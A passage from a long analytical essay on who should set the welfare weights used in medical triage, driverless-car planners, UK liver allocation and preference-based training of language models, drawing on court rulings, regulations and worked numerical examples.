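The Federal Constitutional Court upheld their complaint. Its *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* (2021) describes DIVI's recommendations as an expert group's informal, non-binding consensus. The order accepts ranking patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness, because this doesn't require a judgement about what anyone's life is worth. It distinguishes this from ranking by long-term survival, under which disabled people with a shorter life expectancy would regularly lose out and the aim would become "maximising human lifespans as such". A German hospital may therefore allocate treatment to save the most lives, but it would have a very weak legal basis for allocating it to save the most life-years.

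The court let the complainants bring their case before a doctor had turned them away, because it accepted a real risk of this as enough. A cyclist who thinks a car's software makes it pass too closely can usually sue only after a crash.

The German parliament changed the law in December 2022. Under section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and had to disregard disability, age and frailty. Two experienced doctors had to agree on each decision, and they couldn't withdraw treatment from one patient to give it to another. A rule like this can lead to more deaths. In the Rochester simulation, ranking patients by age saved about 12 more lives per 1,000 patients than ranking them by SOFA score alone. A legislature can decide that equal treatment is worth such a loss and answer to voters for it, but a software supplier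 would find that decision much harder to justify.

Fourteen doctors challenged the law with support from the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, and the court struck it down on September 23, 2025. As the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) explains, the judges held that the federal parliament had no power to regulate triage, so the law infringed doctors' freedom to practise their occupation. They didn't decide whether the law's criteria were lawful, and two of the eight judges dissented. The duty to protect disabled patients remains, but it now probably falls to the 16 states.

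Each side welcomed the rules that gave it more control. In 2020, DIVI had called the lack of legal certainty an "unbearable" burden on doctors, but when the law was struck down, the medical chamber in Bremen (Ärztekammer Bremen) welcomed the decision in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* ("Doctors' freedom to choose treatments is very important", 2025). The German Disability Council replied that protection from discrimination isn't a medical skill, so the states mustn't leave the criteria to medical societies or individual doctors. Its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse* (April 2026) demands at least as large a role for disabled people's organisations as for the medical societies.

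The council is right about who should choose the metric, but it also wants to stop doctors from comparing the survival chances of patients who all have a real prospect of surviving. Suppose two patients need each bed, one with an 80% chance of survival and the other with 20%. Choosing by lottery would save an average of 50 people per 100 beds, while treating the patient more likely to survive would save 80. People at risk of discrimination should help to write the rule, but other patients have a stake in it too.

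In June 2026 Germany's state health ministers agreed that the country needs a triage statute. They commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass one or the federal parliament must, according to the minutes of their meeting (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026). The legislature that passes the statute could set the metric itself and leave the forecasts to doctors. The 2021 ruling points towards this arrangement, since it leaves final responsibility for medical assessments with the treating doctor.

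### A commission for driverless cars

For cars, the German government began with a panel of 14 experts, appointed by the transport minister and chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The panel first met in September 2016. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a Catholic bishop, as well as a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and the president of Germany's largest motoring club. None of them represented an organisation of pedestrians, cyclists or disabled people. The panel had more relevant knowledge than most legislatures, but people outside the car were the least represented.

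The resulting report, the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), strictly prohibits distinctions by age, gender or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable, and also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another. Yet it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which seems to contradict the ban on offsetting.

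The commission's answer resembles ex ante contractualism. When a programmer writes the software, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a rule that minimises injuries is in everyone's interest, even that of the people it later harms, provided it reduces every road user's risk equally. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. But once a car faces particular people, it may not sacrifice one to save several. The commission's members couldn't agree on what the car should do if all of those people were already in danger.

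The condition about equal risk is demanding, because a rule that spares larger groups gives less protection to people who usually travel alone. On a strict reading, the condition would forbid a car from just minimising the number of injuries. A looser reading, that everyone should be safer than they are with human drivers, would allow this, but it would also allow some people's safety to improve much more than others'.

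The commission only advised the government. *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to implement the commission's rules. In 2021 parliament put some of them into the Road Traffic Act. A driverless car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority and, if it can't avoid endangering one person or another, must not weight them by personal characteristics. These requirements cover the rare case where the car must endanger someone, but not the far more common choice of how much room to give a cyclist.

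### What the law requires of AI systems

The EU's AI Act classes some of these systems as high-risk, including those that triage emergency patients or decide which emergency calls get help first (Annex III). Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Public bodies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use one. It is less clear whether Annex III covers a system that ranks people on a transplant waiting list, and the Act leaves most rules for cars to separate vehicle legislation.

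These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III.

The Act also doesn't specify which metric a hospital should use. A system that counted lives and one that counted life-years could both have good data, complete logs and a doctor supervising them. The Act's most useful provision for a patient who loses out may be the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. If the hospital has to explain that the patient came second because of their life expectancy, the patient at least knows what to challenge.

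In the United States, a 2024 regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as AI. It forbids health providers that receive federal money to discriminate through these tools by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. From May 2025 it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

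The regulation puts the duty on the hospital, which may know much less than the developer about how the system works. It allows some uses of age and disability, since a patient's age may be medically relevant. The separate rule on valuing disabled people's lives is more specific because it addresses the metric itself. Both rules would allow a hospital to count lives but don't require it to.

### What developers have published

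A developer could choose the metric for every hospital that uses its model, but developers of general-purpose models have mostly avoided doing so. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models tells them to consider how likely and how severe a harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects, and whether those who bear the risk have agreed to it. It relies on judgement instead of a formula, apart from a short list of things Claude must never do whatever the benefits. It doesn't specify how many older people's lives equal one younger person's, or whether to count life-years.

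The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, are no more specific. They tell models to apply the same standards to everyone regardless of demographic details, except where those details are relevant. But people disagree about whether age is relevant to who gets a ventilator.

This restraint is reasonable, because otherwise one company would be setting a rule for patients in many countries with different laws. But a model without a stated rule still has weights from training that nobody chose deliberately.

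Designers of vehicle software face the same problem when they leave the moral rule open. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method in which every road user has a claim on the car, and the worse the injury they might suffer, the stronger the claim. Each person also has a "valence" based on who they are, which could reflect age, profession or being the car's passenger. Evans and colleagues note that the German commission's rule would leave little except categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian". They acknowledge that, although the method can accommodate many moral views, the car acts on whatever principle its designers chose. Someone must still have the authority to choose the numbers the method uses.

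### Letting users set their own car's ethics

In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed that a self-driving car should have an "ethical knob" that the user could set to put passengers first, put other people first, or treat everyone impartially. The German commission's report offers some support for the idea. It describes a driver on a hillside road who must either go over the cliff or head towards children playing in the road. A human driver would decide whether to risk dying for the children, but in an automated car a programmer has already decided, possibly under instructions from the state. The Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* includes an interview with Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, under the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

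But the knob's setting also affects people who didn't choose it. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* describes an automated SUV, carrying one person, that can't stop before it reaches a car stranded across the road with two people inside. The SUV can continue into the car, hit a wall, or swerve across the path of an oncoming truck, whose driver will probably swerve into the stranded car.

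| What the SUV does | Risk to its own occupant | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the stranded car | 10% chance of a moderately serious injury | About 1 |
| Hits the wall | 30% chance of serious injury, 2% chance of death | 0.02 |
| Swerves across the road | 10% chance of a minor injury | 1.26 |

(The last figure is a 70% chance that the truck hits the car, times a 90% chance that this kills both people inside.) A setting that put the occupant first would lead to the swerve, which causes 63 times as many expected deaths as hitting the wall. The occupant can accept danger for themselves but has no right to accept it for the people in the stranded car.

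Letting everyone choose could also leave everyone worse off. Suppose the selfish setting cuts a user's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million but adds a total of 3 in a million to other people's risk. Each user gains by choosing it, whatever everyone else does. If all users choose it and share the added risk equally, each user's risk rises by 2 in a million. The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller have used this kind of reasoning to argue for one mandatory setting. Pedestrians fare even worse because they bear the added risk without the protection.

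A limited version of the knob is easier to defend. It would let an adult travelling alone accept more risk than the law requires in order to spare others. This would preserve the hillside driver's freedom to make a sacrifice without making anyone else less safe. The option would have to switch off when a child was in the back seat.

### What a citizens' panel can add

In England, NICE set up a Citizens Council in 2002. Its 30 members, chosen from the public to reflect the population, spent several days at a time questioning experts and debating a moral issue. They concluded that NICE should not value health more highly in one age group than another, or take into account people's social roles at different ages. NICE could consider age where age indicated how much a patient would benefit or what risks they faced.

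Respondents to the quick surveys described earlier often favoured people with jobs or young children, whereas the council rejected the use of social roles. This difference is only suggestive evidence that discussion can change which preferences people are willing to turn into policy, because the council was small and the questions were different.

The Citizens Council could advise NICE but not bind it. In 2006 most members supported a "rule of rescue", under which the health service would sometimes spend more than usual to save an identified person in immediate danger. NICE declined to adopt one, explaining that the money would come from other patients who are just as real but can't be identified. This argument is strong, and NICE gave its reasons publicly, as anyone who overrules a panel should. NICE has since replaced the council with a programme of public discussions called NICE Listens.

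Panels are also too small to represent everyone a metric might harm. If one person in 2,000 has a particular disability, a random panel of 30 has about a 1.5% chance of including someone with that disability. A panel judging QALYs should therefore hear from disabled people as witnesses instead of relying on its members to represent them.

### From a health budget to a private product

NICE's use of QALYs would be a poor defence for a car maker that decided to minimise lost QALYs. NICE compares treatments for a public service, publishes its methods and hears appeals. A patient who doesn't get one drug can still benefit from other treatments that the same budget pays for, whereas a cyclist whom a car passes too closely gets nothing from the passenger's shorter journey. The service NICE advises also has a limited budget, while a car maker can often make everyone safer by having its cars drive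 more slowly, and may hold back because customers would dislike it. The objection that QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives would also apply more directly to the car maker.

Firms can reply that they have to choose something, since no passing distance is neutral. If a company isn't allowed to borrow a metric from a public body, it will have to invent one or let engineers decide without calling it a moral choice, and neither is obviously better. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants firms to stay out of ethics altogether, but having to choose doesn't give a firm the authority to choose however it likes. Human drivers also decide how much risk to impose on others, and they do so under traffic laws they didn't write.

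Competition makes it risky to rely on firms' good intentions. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics* cites a US study in which most consumers preferred to buy cars that put their occupants first. Such cars will probably belong mainly to richer people at first, so they would shift danger onto poorer people in ordinary cars. The chapter argues that every firm has a duty not to be the first to sell such cars, but that once one firm does, its competitors are probably permitted to follow. If so, voluntary restraint lasts only until one company breaks it, which is a strong reason for a regulator to set a minimum standard for all firms.

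Until a regulator chooses the metric, a firm has most reason to count everyone's injuries equally, publish the weights it uses and invite criticism from people who aren't its customers. Equal weights are close to what the German commission accepted, and a firm needs no special authority to decline to rank people by age or health. It would still have to decide how much a passenger's time is worth compared with a cyclist's safety, which the German law doesn't settle.

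## Risk weights in vehicle planners and organ-allocation algorithms

A driverless car's software gives each possible path a score, so its designers have to put numbers on a passenger's time and a cyclist's safety. The designers of the UK's liver-offering scheme had to put a number on what each patient would gain from a transplant. In both systems, choices that look technical affect who bears the risk.

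### A cost function for a driverless car

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an early academic design whose code is public. The planner generates many possible paths for the car, estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user, and follows the path with the lowest cost. A moment later it starts again. For each person,

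**risk = probability of collision × harm.**

The probability of a collision comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm is the chance, from 0 to 1, that the collision would cause a serious injury. The researchers fitted the harm model to US crash records, using speed, mass, the angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. They deliberately left out age, gender and quality of life, so the planner does not give older pedestrians extra room.

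The cost of a path is normally its risk cost plus a mobility cost for slow progress and a comfort cost for harsh braking or steering. The risk cost is

**w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average gap + w₃ × (worst harm)^γ − w₁ × responsibility.**

- Average risk is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users.
- The average gap is the difference in risk between two people, averaged over every pair.
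- Worst harm is the most severe injury that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely it is. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks this term.
- Responsibility is a discount for people who create danger. Each person has a number *r* from 0 to just under 1, and an *r* of 0.5 removes half of that person's risk from the average. Breaking traffic rules raises *r*. Drivers of motor vehicles always have a small *r*, because heavy, fast vehicles bring most of the danger to the road.

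The published formula for responsibility subtracts *r* times a person's whole risk, but the average includes only that person's risk divided by the number of road users. Used as written, the formula would reward the car for endangering anyone whose *r* was more than 1 divided by the number of road users. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to rule that out, so the example below divides the discount by the number of road users too.

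The planner also has a cap on acceptable risk. It may choose a path that exceeds the cap only if every path does, and it then ignores mobility and comfort. Geisslinger and colleagues leave society to agree on the cap and the weights.

### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose a car with one passenger can overtake a cyclist in two ways while another car approaches. In a close pass, the car stays in its lane and has a 14-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist, which would cause a harm of 0.5. A wide pass cuts that chance to 4 in a million but adds a 5-in-a-million chance of a head-on collision, which would cause a harm of 0.6 each to the passenger and the oncoming driver. The table gives risks in millionths.

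| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 14 × 0.5 = 7 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 |
| Average risk | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Average gap | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| Worst harm | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If only average risk counts, the car makes the close pass and the cyclist bears all the danger. If the average gap has the same weight, the close pass scores 7.00 and the wide pass 3.33, so the car chooses the lower score and gives the cyclist more room. The choice changes once the weight on the gap is a little over a twelfth of the weight on average risk.

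The worst-harm term favours the close pass, because a head-on collision would be worse than hitting the cyclist. When γ is 1, this term is about 200,000 times as large as the average risk, so it alone determines the choice even if all the terms have equal weights. With equal weights, the car makes the wide pass only if γ is above about 24.5.

Responsibility can also change the planner's choice. If the oncoming driver is speeding and has an *r* of 0.5, the wide pass's average risk falls by 0.5, to 2.17. A planner that preferred the close pass on average risk alone would now choose the wide one. A cap of 5 in a million on anyone's risk would also lead it to choose the wide pass, whatever the weights, because the close pass exposes the cyclist to a risk of 7 in a million.

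The car could also wait behind the cyclist, which we assume would take five seconds longer and add no risk. If only average risk and time count, a planner that makes the close pass instead gives those five seconds more weight than a 7-in-a-million chance of a serious injury. This values a serious injury at less than 714,000 seconds of delay (about eight days), or less than $4,000 at $20 an hour. A designer who chose the mobility weight because it made the car drive smoothly might never notice this implied value.

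The risk the planner will impose on one person to save time also rises with the number of people nearby, because the planner averages risk over everyone it detects but doesn't average the passenger's delay. With ten people in view instead of three, the same weights would let the car impose a risk of 23 in a million on the cyclist to save the same five seconds.

### Testing planners in simulation

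Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner, with equal weights, through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They left out responsibility because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, their planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less danger than the selfish one did, with only a small disadvantage for the car.

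The simulated crashes gave weaker support for a fairer distribution of risk. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the new planner as under the selfish one, which the researchers attribute to the small number of crashes and to errors in the risk model. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the planner's own risk estimates, which it is designed to reduce.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* objects that the 2022 planner assesses every danger from the car's point of view. This is only partly right. The 2022 harm model distinguishes between a cyclist and a person in a car, but the planner doesn't account for what other people can see. A driver who has the car in a blind spot can't predict its next move, and may be in more danger than the car's sensors suggest.

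The newer planner, published in February 2026, estimates the risk to the car and the risk to the other road user in each encounter, given how well that person can predict the car. Its egoistic setting minimises the risk to the car, which gives other people a welfare weight of 0. Its altruistic setting minimises the risk to the other road user, which gives the car's passengers a weight of 0. Its collective setting minimises the average of the two risks, which weights everyone equally.

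The researchers tested the settings in 683 scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a US highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At the T-junctions, the car covered only about 1% less distance under the collective setting. The altruistic setting produced the most total risk because, compared with the collective setting, it put the car in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer.

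These results depend on levels of uncertainty that the researchers set by hand, because models of what other road users expect are still at an early stage. The measure also counts some surprise as risk. Cutting in front of a slower car may be safe but frighten the people in it. A designer may well want the car to avoid frightening people, but fear should then have its own weight instead of counting as a risk of injury.

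### Helmets and heavy vehicles

Minimising harm can penalise people for protecting themselves, as in the earlier case of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Suppose a helmet reduces the harm of a collision from 0.6 to 0.4. A car that has to pass between the riders minimises total harm by moving towards the one with the helmet. If this raises that rider's chance of a collision by more than half, the rider would have been safer without the helmet, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. When most cars drive this way, riders have a reason not to wear helmets.

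Leaving helmets out of the calculation would remove the incentive to ride without one. Giving the bareheaded rider an *r* of one third would also remove it, by reducing that rider's 0.6 to 0.4, but the car would then have to assign blame. Either method would result in somewhat more total injury than minimising harm.

The 2022 planner can't detect helmets, but its use of mass creates a similar problem. In its harm model, a collision changes each vehicle's speed in proportion to the other vehicle's share of their combined mass. When a 1.5-tonne car hits a 1-tonne car, its speed changes by 40% of the speed at which they meet, and the lighter car's by 60%. If it hits a 2.5-tonne SUV instead, its speed changes by 62.5% and the SUV's by 37.5%. A planner that protected only other people would therefore keep closer to the SUV, while one that protected only its own passengers would keep closer to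 the small car, which would give other drivers a reason to buy heavier vehicles.

### What an 82% reduction leaves open

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published crash data for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 182 instead of 1,023. (The comparison excludes freeways and allows for crashes that drivers don't report.)

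The breakdown rules out a very uneven distribution that the total alone would not reveal, in which all 182 of the remaining crashes involved pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Human drivers would have had about 200 injury crashes with these groups, so in that case their crashes would have fallen by only 9%, even with an overall reduction of 82%.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
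|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Every type of crash in the table became less common, but rear-end crashes' share of injury crashes rose from about a sixth to nearly half. These results would satisfy a rule that automation must make each group safer, but not a rule that it must help all groups equally.

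The airbag figures also suggest that people inside Waymos may have gained more than people in the vehicles that collide with them. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself fell by 95%, from 1.06 to 0.05 per million miles, while crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell from 1.61 to 0.29. Subtracting the first rate from the second leaves the crashes in which only another vehicle's airbag went off, and these fell by 56%, from 0.55 to 0.24. Human drivers who hit Waymos from behind would produce the same pattern, because front airbags tend to go off in the car that runs into something, so the figures don't show that the software favours its passengers.

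Crash data can't reveal the weights in a planner either. A car that avoids most crashes because it detects hazards well and reacts quickly could have much the same crash record under many different weights.

### How the UK scores liver patients

The UK's liver scheme ranks patients by transplant benefit, which is how much a transplant would add to their predicted survival. A working group recommended this measure in November 2014, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's policy. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the two statistical models behind the score, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor.

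Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the designers stopped both predictions at five years because data for that period were readily available and longer records were not.

A simplified example shows what the cap does. If someone's death rate is a constant *h* per year, the time they can expect to live within the next *T* years is

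**(1 − e^(−hT)) ÷ h.**

Suppose a younger patient's death rate is 0.15 a year without a liver transplant and 0.03 with one, while an older, sicker patient's rate is 0.40 without a transplant and 0.05 with one. The table gives the years of life each would gain from the liver.

| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 10.1 |
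| No limit | 26.7 | 17.5 |

The younger patient would gain nine more years than the older one over a lifetime, but scores only half as high under a five-year cap. A cap of ten or even twenty years wouldn't put the younger patient first. The cap would have to be about 29 years in this example, though real death rates rise with age, so a shorter one might be enough.

The cap also changes what the score measures. Narayanan and colleagues point out that most patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the next five years with a transplant, so expected survival with a transplant hardly varies between patients. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without one. This comes close to treating the sickest first, which the service had decided against in favor of ranking patients by benefit.

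A patient group had identified the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In its response to the official consultation, the group warned that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It also argued that long waits especially harm young people's careers and family lives.

### What happened to younger patients

The scheme's critics were right about age. In a 2024 modelling study, Attia and colleagues found that the algorithm predicted more benefit for older patients, even some who weren't ill enough to qualify for the list, than for many younger patients with severe disease. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations, quotes this finding. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. Palak Trivedi,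 a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were.

The effect on waiting is harder to measure. The charities say that some groups wait much longer than others, and they quote a patient who waited more than three years before a transplant at 39. The algorithm allocates livers from donors who died of a brain injury, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, found a statistically significant change in the ages of the people who received them. That change could have other causes, and the review's overall waiting figures combine all ages. Of the adults who joined the list in 2023/24, 61% had a transplant within a year.

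The benefit to patients as a whole is also less clear than the designers hoped. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which allocating by transplant benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most life-years. Since the scheme began, 6% to 12% of adults have died or become too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on when they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before it. Some of the later figures cover the pandemic, which disrupted transplants.

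The service has corrected other faults in the score. The original version predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. As a result, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. The service updated the models in October 2022 but kept the five-year cap. In May 2023, it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the score.

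An official review has since proposed a larger change. In a draft that PSC Support's *NLOS* responded to in September 2025, the review recommended a simpler score based on need. It advised against using age as an unadjusted variable and called for extra points for some diagnoses, a tool for calculating scores and an immediate appeals process. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation.

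A score based on need would still penalise younger patients for being likely to survive the next few years unless it left out or adjusted for age. Even then, it would not count the decades they could gain, which the charities had asked the service to consider. The draft also suggested measuring patients' quality of life while they wait. Poor quality of life would then raise a patient's priority, whereas in a QALY count it can make saving the patient's life appear less valuable.

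### Sums, limits and priority orders

A designer can build a value into a system as a term in a weighted sum, a hard limit or a strict order of priorities. The 2022 planner combines a weighted sum with a hard limit, while the liver scheme applies a strict order of priorities before it uses its score. According to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers go first to super-urgent patients, who would soon die without one, then to patients with hepatoblastoma, a rare liver cancer, and then to those who also need an intestine, heart or lungs.

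A weighted sum always produces a recommendation and can express any exchange rate between safety, fairness and time. But it allows enough small benefits to outweigh a serious harm, and extreme weights can produce absurd results. In the cyclist example, another path might give all three people a risk of 6 in a million. Everyone would be worse off than with the wide pass, but the gap between their risks would be zero. If the planner weights the gap more than five times as heavily as average risk, it will choose this path and violate the Pareto principle.

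A hard limit protects people whatever the weights are, but it treats all risks below it the same. It can also rule out a path that slightly exceeds it but would make everyone else much safer. And a limit on each manoeuvre doesn't limit the total risk a person faces over many manoeuvres. A cyclist whom cars pass 2,000 times a year, at a risk of just under 5 in a million each time, has almost a 1% chance of a serious injury each year, even though no car has exceeded the limit. Setting the limit low enough to prevent this might leave a car unable to move in traffic, which engineers call the freezing robot problem.

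Under a strict order of priorities, the second value is used only to break ties on the first. A car that put safety strictly first would wait behind a cyclist for an hour to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. Because calculated risks are almost never exactly equal, the passenger's time would almost never affect the car's choice.

Treating similar risks as ties doesn't solve this. Suppose a planner picks the safer of two paths unless their risks differ by less than 1 in a million, in which case it picks the faster one. It chooses a path with a risk of 2.8 in a million over a slower one with a risk of 2.0, and an even faster path with a risk of 3.6 over the one with 2.8. But it chooses the path with 2.0 over the path with 3.6. For each path, there is another that the planner would choose over it, so the car's choice depends on the order in which it compares them.

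A strict ranking can also leave people at the bottom waiting indefinitely. Some liver patients are on the list because of symptoms such as unbearable itching, and they would rarely come first in a ranking by risk of death. The UK scheme therefore sets aside a random tenth of the livers that reach its non-urgent adult list for a separate group that includes these patients. In its first seven and a half years, excluding the first wave of the pandemic, the scheme set aside 491 of 4,910 livers in this way.

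Priority orders work best when few people qualify for the top group. Super-urgent patients have made up about 11% of UK liver registrations since 2017, so most livers remain available for everyone else. If half the patients counted as super-urgent, the score would decide far fewer cases, and the definition of "super-urgent" would matter more than any weight in the score.

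## Training a language model to follow a chosen metric

The designers of a vehicle planner or a liver score write its welfare weights down as numbers, whereas a language model's welfare weights result from its training. A developer who wants the model to count lives, or to favour the worse off, therefore has to find a way to teach it that rule.

### How ordinary training adds people up

Most developers train their models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs. The developer pools the comparisons and gives each output a score *u*, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring output *a* to output *b* is as close as possible to

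**e^u(a) ÷ (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).**

The model then learns to produce outputs with high scores. The formula treats all the comparisons as if one slightly inconsistent person had made them.

Suppose a city trains a model to advise on road layouts, and ten raters compare a faster junction with a safer one. Eight of them drive, and the faster junction would save each of them an hour a year. The other two cycle, and each would lose ten hours of expected life a year if the faster junction were built. If they all choose what is better for themselves, the faster junction wins 80% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although the drivers gain eight hours in total and the cyclists lose twenty. The scores would be the same if each cyclist stood to lose a thousand hours, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not by how much.

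*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained model produces. If an hour is one unit of utility, the safer junction is worth 2 units per rater and the faster one 0.8. A model that always recommends the faster junction has a distortion of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under their assumptions, RLHF has the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each question and copying that person's answer. The model would then recommend the safer junction, which the cyclists prefer, one time in five. It would never do so if the developer set it to always give its highest-scoring answer. Recruiting five drivers and five cyclists would produce a tie, so whoever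 hires the raters also sets the welfare weights.

With three or more options, the result also depends on which other options are included. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons each wins against the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. If each person compares every pair of colours, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so red comes first even though most people like blue best. Without green, which is nobody's favourite, blue would beat red by three to two. Blue's supporters could also make blue win by pretending to prefer green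 to red.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences is implicitly a collective decision rule. Developers can at least find out where the rule matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible scores for each output instead of just one, and a wide range can be a sign that raters disagree.

### One vector for a model's effects

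Wojtowicz and colleagues propose learning each person's preferences separately, then combining them by a rule that the designer chooses openly. They describe each option by a list of features, such as how many years of life a kidney patient would gain and how many years the patient has waited. Each respondent *n* has a list of weights, θₙ, for how much each feature matters to them. To calculate an option's utility for that respondent, they multiply each feature by its weight and add the results.

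For each decision, let α be the difference in features between the two options and *p* the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is

**ψ = average over all decisions of (p − ½) × α.**

The vector ψ measures how much more of each feature the model's choices deliver than coin tosses would. Respondent n's welfare is θₙ · ψ, which multiplies each feature's impact by its importance to that respondent and adds up the results.

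Suppose a model faces two equally common choices. Patient A would gain ten more years of life than patient B, who has waited four years longer. Patient C would gain two more years than patient D, who has waited six years longer. Five respondents value only years of life and a sixth values only waiting time, each at 1 per year.

| Patients chosen | Impact on years of life | Impact on years waited | Total welfare of the six respondents |
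|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 3 | −2.5 | 12.5 |
| A and D | 2 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| B and C | −2 | −0.5 | −10.5 |
| B and D | −3 | 2.5 | −12.5 |

If the model can also choose at random, it can reach any point in the parallelogram with these four points as its corners. The parallelogram is a convex set, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Finding the best model then means maximising a weighted sum over a convex set, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Here the best model chooses A and C.

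### Limits on harm

Choosing A and C leaves the sixth respondent with a welfare of −2.5, which is worse than coin tosses would give them. The designer can require that nobody's welfare fall below a floor. With a floor of zero, the best model always picks A, but picks C only one time in six and D otherwise. Total welfare falls from 12.5 to 10.8.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. In the example, the floor raises the sixth respondent's weight from 1 to 1.67. C and D are then tied, and a lottery between them satisfies the floor. A floor can also apply to a group's average preferences. Setting everyone's floor at the highest level that all can reach produces a form of maximin.

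These floors protect survey respondents from a model that makes choices they dislike, but not patients, who may not have answered the survey. However, the method allows a limit on any feature, so a designer could include disability as a feature and require its impact to be at least zero. The model would then choose the disabled patient in at least half of its choices between a disabled and a non-disabled patient. That is closer to what most people would mean by a limit on harm, though it ignores how much each patient would gain.

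### What the kidney data show

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to Boerstler and colleagues' data on choices between kidney patients. The patients differed in five features: elderly dependents, years of life gained, obesity, weekly working hours and years on the waiting list. Respondents mostly agreed on whether a feature should count for or against a patient, but disagreed about how much.

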